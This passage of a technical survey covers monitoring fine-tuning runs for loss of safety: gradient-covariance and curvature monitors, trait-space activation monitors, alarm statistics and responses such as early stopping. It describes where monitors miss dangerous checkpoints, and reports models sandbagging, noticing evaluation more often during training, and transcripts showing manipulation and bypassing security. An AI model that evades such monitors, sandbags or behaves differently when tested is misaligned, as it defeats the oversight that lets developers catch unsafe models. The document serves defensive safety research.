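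A first-order monitor can miss some damage because training steps are finite. Suppose batch noise randomly moves x up or down by 0.1 in each step. Each step then lowers s = −4x² by 0.04 on average, but the first-order predictions average to zero because the noise is independent of the safety gradient before the step. When s is quadratic, using the average of the safety gradients before and after each step (the trapezoidal rule) recovers this loss exactly.

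The t⁴ law is a local lower bound. It applies only after the t² drift has outgrown any small initial first-order movement, and only up to some unspecified time. The printed proof also subtracts an error term of order t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, if both constants are 1, the error term is 0.001 and the t⁴ term is 0.0001, so the proof doesn't establish the law. A tighter argument might succeed, since a KL divergence can't be negative, but it would have to account for other terms of order t⁴.

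The claim that damage is inevitable assumes that training starts where safety is at a maximum. From other starting points, drift along the sensitive directions could raise safety as easily as lower it. An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker condition, but any non-zero safety gradient would violate that condition too.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test the fourth power. The appendices contain proofs, more Fisher measurements and training settings, but no record of damage over time. A simple, direct test would plot the KL divergence against training time on logarithmic axes and check for a slope of 4. A sudden rise in harmful answers wouldn't confirm the fourth power, because the refusal rate can drop suddenly when a steadily falling margin crosses zero. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) also derives a first-order account in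 which safety changes slowly while a model is almost fully safe, because saturation scales down the change.

### The Overlap Score

The experiments test low-rank sensitivity and a measure of damage called the Overlap Score. Springer and colleagues estimated F for Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues, which give the curvature along F's main directions, fell steeply in every layer. Some of this drop was guaranteed, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so the steep fall among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence of low-rank sensitivity. However, the results of Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that these high-curvature directions aren't specific to safety.

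The Overlap Score inserts the weight change from a finished fine-tuning run into the damage formula:

OS = Δwᵀ F Δw

Springer and colleagues computed it for each weight matrix in compressed form, after training on seven datasets. A judge model then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

When all the weights were trained, the curvature-based Overlap Score distinguished risky financial advice, bad medical advice and openly harmful data from the harmless datasets. LLaMA's harmfulness ratings ranged from 3.65 to 4.51 after training on the first group, compared with 1.38 to 1.77 for the harmless datasets. But the score missed 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected with a first-order method, by comparing gradients. Training on these examples raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70, yet their Overlap Score did not clearly differ from the scores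 of harmless data.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA creates new dominant directions, making the original model's Fisher matrix a poor guide. Fine-tuning with LoRA on two harmless datasets also left LLaMA's rating at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

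The score can't show whether curvature caused the damage. It uses the total weight change, so it gives the same result whether the weights moved along sensitive directions from the first step or turned towards them later. It also requires a completed training run, so these results don't show that it gives advance warning.

### Sharper safety curvature near the output

To measure how the safety curvature changes, Guo and colleagues built an empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from the gradients of the log-probability of fixed refusals to 100 harmful prompts. They call the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue the sharpness. Extra safety training reduced the sharpness about 100-fold in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

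They then fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Most middle layers became even flatter, but sharpness rose 11.2-fold in the final layer's down-projection, the last matrix in that layer's feed-forward network. As a control, they trained another copy on science questions and then fine-tuned it on the same 100 examples. Its sharpness on science questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. The control's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, while the safety-trained model's attack success rate rose from zero to 59.6%.

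Rising sharpness could be a result of lost safety rather than its cause. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the refusal's probability, so it grows as the refusal becomes less likely. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.967, this factor alone multiplies the squared gradient by about 11. That doesn't explain why the increase in sharpness was concentrated in the final layers. But Guo and colleagues measured sharpness only after safety had collapsed, so their measurements don't show which change came first.

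The finding is mildly encouraging for covariance monitoring. If the refusal gradients mostly point the same way, an 11.2-fold rise in sharpness makes the safety gradient in that matrix about 3.3 times longer. A monitor that recomputes ∇s would detect this increased sensitivity.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently different conclusion in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They varied the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along two directions and compared the curvature of the loss before and after fine-tuning. The curvature pattern differed by only 1.46% on harmful content but by 20.37% on general text. However, they compared the patterns using a correlation, which ignores any uniform increase in sharpness, and varying the weights along only two directions could easily miss a change in one matrix.

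Guo and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model into another, to test which layers control refusal. They ran the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced its activations at the first answer token with those of the safety-trained model. Replacing the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, which is the gap between the highest refusal-token score and the highest compliance-token score.

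That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores follow the final layer, so copying its activations copies nearly everything that determines the first token. The smaller effect of patches at earlier layers is more useful, because it suggests that the late layers were overriding a refusal signal that still reached them. This is another reason to log the covariance layer by layer.

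### A near-zero cosine in reinforcement learning

Mathematical skill can fall in a similar way. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on coding, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. The question-answering stage cut mathematical accuracy from 66.49% to 59.90%, even though the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero.

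Those cosines come from a different run, which trained on all four subjects together, so we don't know what a monitor would have shown while accuracy was falling. The near-zero total also combined consistently negative cosines in some parts of the network with positive ones in others. This local conflict, as well as curvature, could explain the drop in accuracy.

Ding and colleagues write the damage as the exact sum of the first-order effect of the whole weight change and a curvature term averaged along the straight line between the old and new weights. They measured the curvature of the mathematics loss along a suspect part of the weight change at four checkpoints, but did not measure the average itself. At the start, the curvature along that part was 4.5 and 7.4 times the curvature along two matched random directions. By the end of the question-answering stage, it had turned negative. Undoing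 that part of the change, which covered 9.8% of the network's units, recovered 57.4% of the lost accuracy. The direction clearly mattered, but a forecast based on its initial curvature would soon have been out of date.

### Adding curvature to a monitor

The full Hessian of an 8-billion-weight model has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. A Hessian-vector product gives its effect along one direction u without building it:

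Hu ≈ [∇L(w + hu) − ∇L(w − hu)] / 2h

This takes two extra gradients. If each is computed on 40,000 tokens and a training batch has 500,000, the two together use about 16% as much compute as one training step. Ding and colleagues used this method to measure curvature. The absolute values depended on h, but the selected direction remained several times more curved than the random ones. They applied the method to saved checkpoints and to mathematics, not to a running safety monitor.

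Adding the curvature of s along the next update, ½ΔwᵀH_sΔw, to the first-order prediction catches damage that grows as t². But under the Alignment Instability Condition, the prediction is still almost zero at the start, because the update has almost no component in the sensitive directions. In the two-weight example, the first step changes only y, and s has no curvature along y.

To detect the coupling, developers would compute H_L∇L and then use a Jacobian-vector product to measure how much the safety outputs change along that direction for each anchor. If the model wrote the anchor responses, the average squared change estimates γ². With 40,000 tokens for each part, the calculation takes about a quarter of the compute of a training step. Springer and colleagues describe the second-order analysis as computationally prohibitive, but γ requires only the product H_L∇L, not the full matrix H_L.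 They propose estimating γ before training to assess risk but did not try it. The two factors in each square would need separate batches, because batch noise would otherwise inflate the estimate. The estimate would also describe plain gradient steps rather than Adam.

Another option is to track how far the weights have moved along the top Fisher directions. Storing 100 such directions for an 8-billion-weight model would take 1.6 TB. A Jacobian-vector product at the starting weights, taken along the total weight change, gives the Overlap Score without the need to store these directions. It takes about 8% as much computation as a training step, plus 16 GB for a copy of the starting weights. Springer and colleagues suggest monitoring this kind of projection during training, but they tested the score only on finished models.

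*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) constrains training by penalising the part of a LoRA update that lies along the top Fisher directions. It reports up to 50% less loss of safety than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, it computes the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, so the directions it selects matter for that task and may not be the ones that refusals depend on. The full method also includes several other penalties, so the improvement may not come from the Fisher penalty alone. Even if that penalty does protect safety, monitoring the same quantity may not give a useful warning.

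Other researchers have used curvature to repair or protect models. Bach and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian from a short history of updates, using only the LoRA weights, so the computation grows with the number of trainable weights rather than its square. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 3.0% of test prompts after this repair, compared with 8.1% after repair with the next-best method. Guo and colleagues tested ASAM, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss and typically needs two gradients per step instead of one. In the Llama model with the most safety training, ASAM reduced the attack success rate after 100 Alpaca examples from 59.6% to 42.1%. Guo and colleagues attribute the benefit to lower sharpness near the output but report no sharpness measurements for the ASAM-trained models.

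Developers could also look several steps ahead by copying the weights and the optimiser's state, training the copy on the next few batches, measuring s and then discarding the copy. Looking ten steps ahead every 100 steps adds about 10% to the compute. A single large step in the current direction would take less compute, but in the two-weight example it would change only y, so developers would not see the damage.

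If the damage to safety grows as t⁴, a trial of the first 10% of a run would show only 0.01% of the final damage, and seeing 1% would require a trial of about a third of the run. The closest published example of such a trial is Wang and colleagues' pilot run, which had to continue until safety had already deteriorated.

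## Comparison with activation monitors and behavioural tests

Developers can monitor a training run by giving the model test questions at intervals and judging its answers, or by measuring how far its activations have shifted since training began. Neither method requires computing a safety gradient. Covariance monitoring is worth the extra complexity only if it gives warnings that these simpler methods don't.

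### What each monitor measures

The gradient covariance shows whether the next training step will raise or lower safety, and how fast. An activation monitor shows how far the model has already moved, and a behavioural test shows what the model does now.

Suppose a model's refusal margin starts at 4.0 and training lowers it by 0.02 per step. If the model always gives the more likely reply, a behavioural test will detect no change until the margin reaches zero at step 200. The logged margin will already have fallen to 3.0 by step 50. The gradient covariance will be negative from the first step, but it would be just as negative in a run that ended harmlessly at step 50. To estimate when refusals will fail, developers need both the margin (4.0 at the start) and its rate of decline (0.02 per step).

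The total change measured by an activation monitor overlaps with the rate of change estimated by a gradient monitor. If s is the projection of the activations onto a trait direction, an activation monitor records s(w_t) − s(w₀). To first order, this equals the sum of the changes a gradient monitor would have predicted at each step. The activation measurement needs only a forward pass and doesn't accumulate approximation errors.

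### What would count as early warning

Lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the point at which behaviour crosses a set threshold:

lead time = T_danger − T_alarm

A late alarm has a negative lead time. A monitor that raised an alarm at step 1 of every run would have the longest possible lead times, so lead time is not very informative without the share of safe runs that trigger an alarm and the share of dangerous runs that don't.

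False alarms are easy to miscount. Suppose a monitor takes a reading every 10 steps and raises alarms from step 40 onward, and the model becomes dangerous at step 60. The alarms at steps 40 and 50 are false if each checkpoint is scored separately, but they are a correct warning 20 steps ahead if the run is scored as a whole. Developers also need results on datasets that were not used to set up the monitor, because they will use it on new data.

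### Trait-space monitoring

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report all of these figures for an activation monitor in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined every prompt with 30 questions. They computed each trait's direction once, before fine-tuning, as the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts.

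Every 10 training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt and projected the average onto the seven directions. They then subtracted the starting values to get the shift along each direction. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converted the seven shifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The alarm went off when the prediction exceeded 6%.

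To set up the monitor, Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics and a mostly harmless mixture that included some harmful requests with compliant answers. At each checkpoint the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They then tested the monitor on three new datasets, which contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations. The tests used three random seeds, giving 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this threshold.

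| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Movement along the main axis of the trait space | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

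Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models generally gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions as the loss on narrow harmful datasets fell. But loss also falls in harmless runs, so falling loss alone does not show that a model is becoming more harmful.

The direction of movement matters as well as the distance. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with unrelated ones such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

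The headline error rates are probably optimistic. Gradient boosting, another way of combining decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 11.6% of safe ones. Tests on the calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer the random forest. Two of the new datasets also resembled the bad medical advice used in calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues left that dataset out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

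The 12 test runs that stayed safe set off no alarms, but all of them used the number sequences, which barely moved the activations. In a harder, matched experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model either on stories that endorsed reckless behaviour in extreme sports or on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. For Llama, the safe stories moved the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones. The monitor still raised false alarms at only 2 of 216 safe checkpoints and missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones. This is better evidence that it detects something more specific than change in the activations. It did worst on Qwen, missing 4 of 8 dangerous checkpoints.

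### When the alarm went off

The alarm came before the model crossed the behavioural threshold in 4 of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in 4. On average the alarm was 0.4 steps early, ranging from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. The longest average lead for any model and dataset was 10 steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama on risky financial advice. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly useful as a low-compute way to decide when to run behavioural tests.

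The design partly explains the short lead times. The random forest learned to predict the rate of misaligned answers at the same checkpoint, so a perfect predictor would have zero lead time. Training it to predict the rate 20 or 50 steps later would be a fairer test of whether activations change first.

The behavioural threshold is also imprecise. If the judge scores all 72 answers, a checkpoint is classified as safe with four misaligned answers but dangerous with five. A single answer can therefore shift the measured crossing by a checkpoint or more, which is as large as most of the lead times.

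### Where the monitor needs recalibration

The monitor was much less reliable when conditions differed from those in calibration.

| Change in conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts for finding the trait directions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B, with calibration on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
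| Qwen 14B, with calibration on the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, after recalibration on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| A model that was already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

In full fine-tuning, the activations reached their full shift within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, but its predicted rates were too low. A lower alarm threshold would have cut missed checkpoints to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues needed the test results to find the right threshold.

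The monitor fails on misaligned starting models because it measures movement, and a model that starts out dangerous can remain so without moving. The gradient covariance has the same limitation. Recalibrating the monitor didn't solve the problem, because at thresholds of 5% or 10% it flagged every checkpoint, safe or not.

An alarm based only on movement along the main axis raised false alarms in long runs, flagging about 69% of checkpoints over 626 steps of harmless training. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding the step number and a long harmless run to the calibration. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of any model's harmless checkpoints. A version with all seven directions and the step number did worse, flagging 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

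Calibration also requires examples of dangerous models. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when it was calibrated without any harmful-advice datasets but with the reckless sports stories added. Removing the sports stories too raised this to 68.0%, because three of the four models then had three or fewer dangerous checkpoints for calibration. The main calibration covered 624 checkpoints from 48 runs and required judging about 45,000 answers. Developers can reuse the calibration only while the model and training method stay similar.

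Fixed trait directions can also become outdated, as refusal directions did in *RefusalGuard*. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can make an old probe inaccurate, but a newly fitted one can still recover the signal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that trait directions from early in pretraining still steer the finished model. These results are compatible because a direction can still influence behaviour when it no longer measures that behaviour accurately.

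### Predicting a shift from the data

Persona vectors are directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025. As Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) recount in *Knowingly Wrong*, the earlier team found that movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the trait. They also proposed using the vectors to screen data before training. For a prompt x with training answer y, the score is

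v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, a stands for the activations and y′ is the answer the model would have given. A high average score for "evil" suggests that the dataset will make the model more malicious.

Kowal and colleagues show that this score is a simplified form of a gradient calculation. If s is the projection onto v, the effect of one training example on s is, up to sign and the learning rate,

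vᵀM∇ₐL

Here ∇ₐL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The matrix M is an activation kernel that describes how a change learned on the training prompt carries over to the anchor prompt. Replacing M with the identity matrix, and ∇ₐL with the difference between the activations for the two answers, gives the persona-vector score up to scale. The score therefore does not account for how strongly the network links the two prompts.

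This simplification seems to matter most when the training data differ from the situations developers care about. When Kowal and colleagues searched for the examples that made a model more "evil", the activation scores worked well on bad medical advice and offensive opinions but were less reliable on mathematical mistakes. A version that used only v·a(x, y) sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, while gradient methods worked better on them.

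However, that simplest version did best on a large set of real conversations. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that version rated safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of them, and its "evil" score was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the other model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with about 1,170 seconds for the gradient method. The gradient methods again included a correction for curvature, which a covariance monitor leaves out.

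Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a case in which persona vectors detected that training data were false but not how much harm the data would do. They taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 recent events, using two kinds of dataset. One came from a model told to assert the false claim, and the other described a world in which the claim was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, yet the two scored similarly on all eight persona vectors tested.

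They did not test gradient methods, arguing that these trace a known behaviour and that none exists before fine-tuning. A covariance monitor avoids this objection because its anchor responses can come from elsewhere. It might still fail, because the gradients Reddy and colleagues computed before fine-tuning barely distinguished insecure from secure code.

Activations can also reveal a change that a behavioural test misses. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. One feature, called the "toxic persona", became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on data of which only 5% was incorrect, even though the model's misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

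The OpenAI result does not show a lead time, because each measurement came from a separate, fully trained model. The models trained on 5% bad data showed no misalignment on that test, so an alarm during their training could have been a false alarm or a sign of a problem the test couldn't detect.

### Hallucination before malicious behaviour

One behaviour may also warn of another. In the ICLR 2026 workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical data with three levels of misalignment. Every two steps, a judge model scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for "evil" (intent to cause harm).

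In the medical runs, hallucination rose before malicious behaviour. Park and colleagues report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps, but their onset times imply a shorter lead. Hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malicious behaviour between steps 14 and 16, a gap of 12 to 14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. Both changes happened within the first 4% of training, so developers who tested the model less often could easily have missed the gap.

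In the mathematical runs, hallucination scores rose above 60 while "evil" scores stayed below 0.75. An alarm based on hallucination would have been a false alarm if it was meant to predict malice. A model that learns from incorrect medical answers will soon give incorrect answers, which may be a simple explanation for the medical result. With one model and two subjects, the study identifies a possible warning sign but can't show how often it would predict correctly.

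### What laboratories report

Published accounts of 2026 models describe both behavioural tests and activation monitors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on monitoring behaviour during training. *Section 4b*, an independent summary of the card, also describes an activation monitor, in which Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and used a sparse autoencoder to look for features linked to reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated.

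*White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, describes a system that flagged transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security. This method is good for choosing which transcripts people should read. But if Anthropic recalculated the percentile for each sample, the system would flag about the same share of transcripts whether the model was improving or getting worse.

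Anthropic looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in Claude Opus 4.6 by comparing behavioural scores at earlier and later checkpoints. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that staff examined the large declines and found no serious problems. Anthropic acknowledged that the test could easily miss subtle sandbagging.

Behavioural tests can become less reliable during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20% during a reinforcement learning run. If a model behaves better on tests it recognises, a lead time measured against those tests will be wrong.

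Anthropic has also said that improving monitoring during reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. Companies don't publish everything they record during training, so the lack of gradient monitors in these accounts doesn't show that nobody uses them.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have recorded gradient covariance and activation drift in the same training runs and compared their warnings. Kowal and colleagues come closest, but they ranked training data rather than monitoring runs in progress.

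Researchers could start by repeating the experiments of Nghiem and colleagues while recording the gradient covariance for a refusal margin and for each of the seven trait directions. They could then calibrate every monitor on the same runs, choose thresholds that give the same rate of false alarms per run, and compare missed runs and lead times on new datasets. The test would need more harmless runs with large activation changes, since these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

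Measurements would also need to be more frequent, because with one reading every 10 steps, full fine-tuning had already finished moving the activations by the first reading. Asking more than 72 questions around the behavioural threshold would give a more precise crossing time.

The most informative comparison would be between the gradient covariance and an activation monitor that also tracks how fast its readings have recently changed. The monitor can estimate this rate by subtracting successive readings, without a safety gradient. If the gradient covariance gave no earlier warning than this monitor, its main advantages would be forecasting the effect of the next update and identifying the training examples responsible for the change.

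## Setting an alarm and responding to it

An alarm needs a rule for how negative the gradient covariance must be, and for how long, before anyone interrupts training. The rule has to allow for the negative readings that also occur in harmless runs.

### Finding a baseline

Two gradients of the same network both reflect features that most text shares, such as grammar, formatting and answer length, so they are not random directions. A cosine of −0.001 between them is therefore weaker evidence of conflict than the comparison with chance suggests, even though random directions in a model with 8 billion weights would have cosines of only about 0.00001.

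In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the gradients of ordinary training examples and the direction from a safety-trained model's weights back to those of its pretrained base. Over all the weights, the cosines were about 0.006. They treated this as close to zero, but it is hundreds of times larger than chance would produce. They then measured the cosine over only the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most in one part of a Qwen model's last layer. The average was 0.276 for examples with large gradients and 0.244 for examples with medium-sized ones. An alarm that compared these values with chance would go off for both groups.

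The baseline should come from harmless runs that use similar data and the same starting model, anchors, optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Developers need to confirm with behavioural tests that those runs were harmless, because ordinary data can also weaken refusals.

### From single readings to a running sum

If 2% of readings in harmless runs cross the alarm threshold, a harmless run with 1,000 readings will produce about 20 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the run down to 5%, developers would need a false-alarm probability of only about 0.005% per reading. If the noise is normally distributed, the threshold must then be 3.9 standard deviations from the baseline mean. A weak conflict could easily last the whole run without crossing it.

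Adding up the readings solves this problem, because a steady conflict grows in proportion to the number of readings, n, while independent noise grows only as √n. Factory engineers use a running sum called CUSUM for the same purpose. Let x be the fall in s that the monitor predicts for one update, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of x in the baseline runs. The rule is

y = (x − μ) / σ

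C_new = max(0, C_old + y − k)

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, recommends setting k to half the shift that developers want to detect, measured in standard deviations. With k = 0.5, readings of 1.2, 0.3, −0.9 and 1.5 bring C to 0.7, 0.5, 0 and 1.0. Resetting C to zero whenever it would become negative keeps a long safe period from delaying a later alarm.

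The table compares the two rules when each has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in 1,000 readings. It assumes independent, normally distributed readings and uses a standard approximation for the running sum.

| Lasting shift in the readings | Average readings until an alarm, single threshold of 3.9σ | Average readings until an alarm, running sum with k = 0.5 and h = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2,800 | 84 |
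| 1σ | 510 | 16 |
| 3σ | 5 | 4 |
| 4σ | 2 | 3 |

A single threshold is faster only for very large shifts, so developers can use both rules together. Even waiting for 16 readings may take too long in a short fine-tuning run, which might last only 40 steps, so short runs need a reading at every step.

Developers should also keep a plain sum of the predicted changes, without subtracting μ. If the baseline runs lowered s slightly, subtracting μ would hide the same decline in the new run. The plain sum is in the units of s, so developers can set its limit according to how large a fall in s is acceptable. For a refusal margin that starts at 4.0, for example, the limit might be a predicted fall of 1.0.

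### Setting the limit from whole runs

Momentum makes successive readings resemble one another, so a limit calculated for independent readings will produce too many false alarms. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes a similar point about deployed models, whose successive interactions also depend on one another. One solution is to set h to the highest value C reaches in any baseline run. With 19 baseline runs, a new harmless run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding h, no matter how the readings within a run depend on one another.

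A limit tuned on one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned alarms for drift in long conversations on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. An alarm based on a running sum caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another measure caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also went off in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations designed not to drift.

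Developers also should not simply raise the limit until false alarms disappear. *KAISEN* (2026), which monitored the fairness of medical risk models, used a running sum to catch 40 of 48 artificial shifts, but it also raised 27 false alarms. A higher limit eliminated the false alarms in one group of patients but delayed detection, and a faulty model would keep scoring patients in the meantime. The paper recommends choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrating on normal data from the population where the model will be used.

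### Checking an alarm

Most alarms may be false even when the monitor is good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training runs are dangerous and the monitor catches 16 of them. If it also goes off in 5% of the 980 safe runs, that adds 49 false alarms, so only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, are real. Developers can save the current weights and let training continue while they investigate, starting with the quickest checks.

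The first check is to repeat the measurement with a new anchor set that covers the same kinds of request in different words. Developers should use the total weight change since C began to rise, because a single update is noisy. If the conflict disappears, the alarm probably depended on the wording of the original anchors.

Next, they should run the bookkeeping check to rule out a faulty estimate. If s really fell, behavioural tests can show whether the model's answers have changed too.

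These tests need enough answers to distinguish a real change from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is a real change. With 1,000 answers from each model, the count would rise from 4 to 9, which could easily happen by chance. Detecting such a rise with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 4,000 answers from each model, while detecting a rise from 2% to 6% takes only about 370. Finding no rise doesn't show that the alarm was false, because the refusal margin can fall before misaligned answers become more common.

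Finally, developers can use the ghost dot-product to find the training examples responsible. The last reading at which C was zero is a rough guide to where to start looking. In the textbook's example, the shift began at the 8th reading and the alarm went off at the 12th, but C had been above zero since the 2nd.

After fixing the problem and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, developers can start C at h/2 instead of zero. With h = 5, this shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average gap between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

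### What each response costs

Several studies have measured how well the main responses work and how much they reduce performance on the intended task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. For each open model that became misaligned, they found the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than a matching model trained on secure code. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on four ordinary datasets, one after another.

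*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) compares several defences used while training Qwen models on insecure code or harmful advice. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tests a defence that restricts a model's internal features.

| Response | Study | Effect on misbehaviour | Effect on the intended task | Added training compute |
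|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Schreiber and Goldstein | No significant misalignment at the chosen checkpoint in all 7 affected runs | Kept 75% to 100% of the skill, 93% on average | None, apart from tests |
| Cut the learning rate to 3% of the default | Schreiber and Goldstein | 76.5% less misalignment in GPT-4o | Kept 97.7% | None |
| Remove high-gradient examples | Bach and colleagues | ASR down from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy up from 59.1% to 60.9% | About 50% more time |
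| Add 5% selected safety data | Kaczér and colleagues | 94.3% less emergent misalignment in the 7B model | Little change | About 5%, plus selecting the data |
| Penalise divergence from the original model | Kaczér and colleagues | Over 90% less in the 7B model | From a slight gain to almost no learning | An extra forward pass |
| Block internal features | Ustaomeroglu and Qu | 93% less at one setting, up to 95% | 4.1% lower, relative to ordinary training | An extra forward pass, plus finding the features |

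The rows are not a ranking, because the models, data and tests differ. In the emergent misalignment studies, the "intended task" was often writing insecure code or giving bad advice, so the loss of performance on a useful task could be different.

**Stopping or slowing down.** Early stopping worked on insecure code because the models mostly learned the task before they became broadly misaligned. It worked less well on reckless medical advice, where the models became misaligned after learning an average of 38.6% of the task, and none could keep 90% of the skill without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose the stopping points after testing the whole run. In one DeepSeek run, the last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40, so there would be little time to detect the problem and stop during training.

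To first order, lowering the learning rate slows learning and damage to safety properties equally. A lower rate helps if the model learns the task before much of the damage occurs and training stops at that point. The GPT-4o result comes from only one reduced learning rate.

**Removing examples.** Bach and colleagues kept the 20% of examples whose gradient lengths were closest to the median. Training on a random 20% gave an ASR of 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, so using less data explains only a small part of the improvement. Limiting the length of each gradient gave 31.2%, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps.

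The average accuracy doesn't show that the filter reduced new learning. Immediately after mathematics training, Qwen3-4B scored 69.9% on mathematics with the filter and 76.6% without it, although the filtered model forgot less during later training. The filter also mostly removes short answers. In an audit of 10,000 examples, the answers with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, so the method may be unsuitable for a task that requires short answers. The filter doesn't use a safety gradient, so developers who have traced an alarm to particular examples could remove those instead, as in the Tulu 3 experiment.

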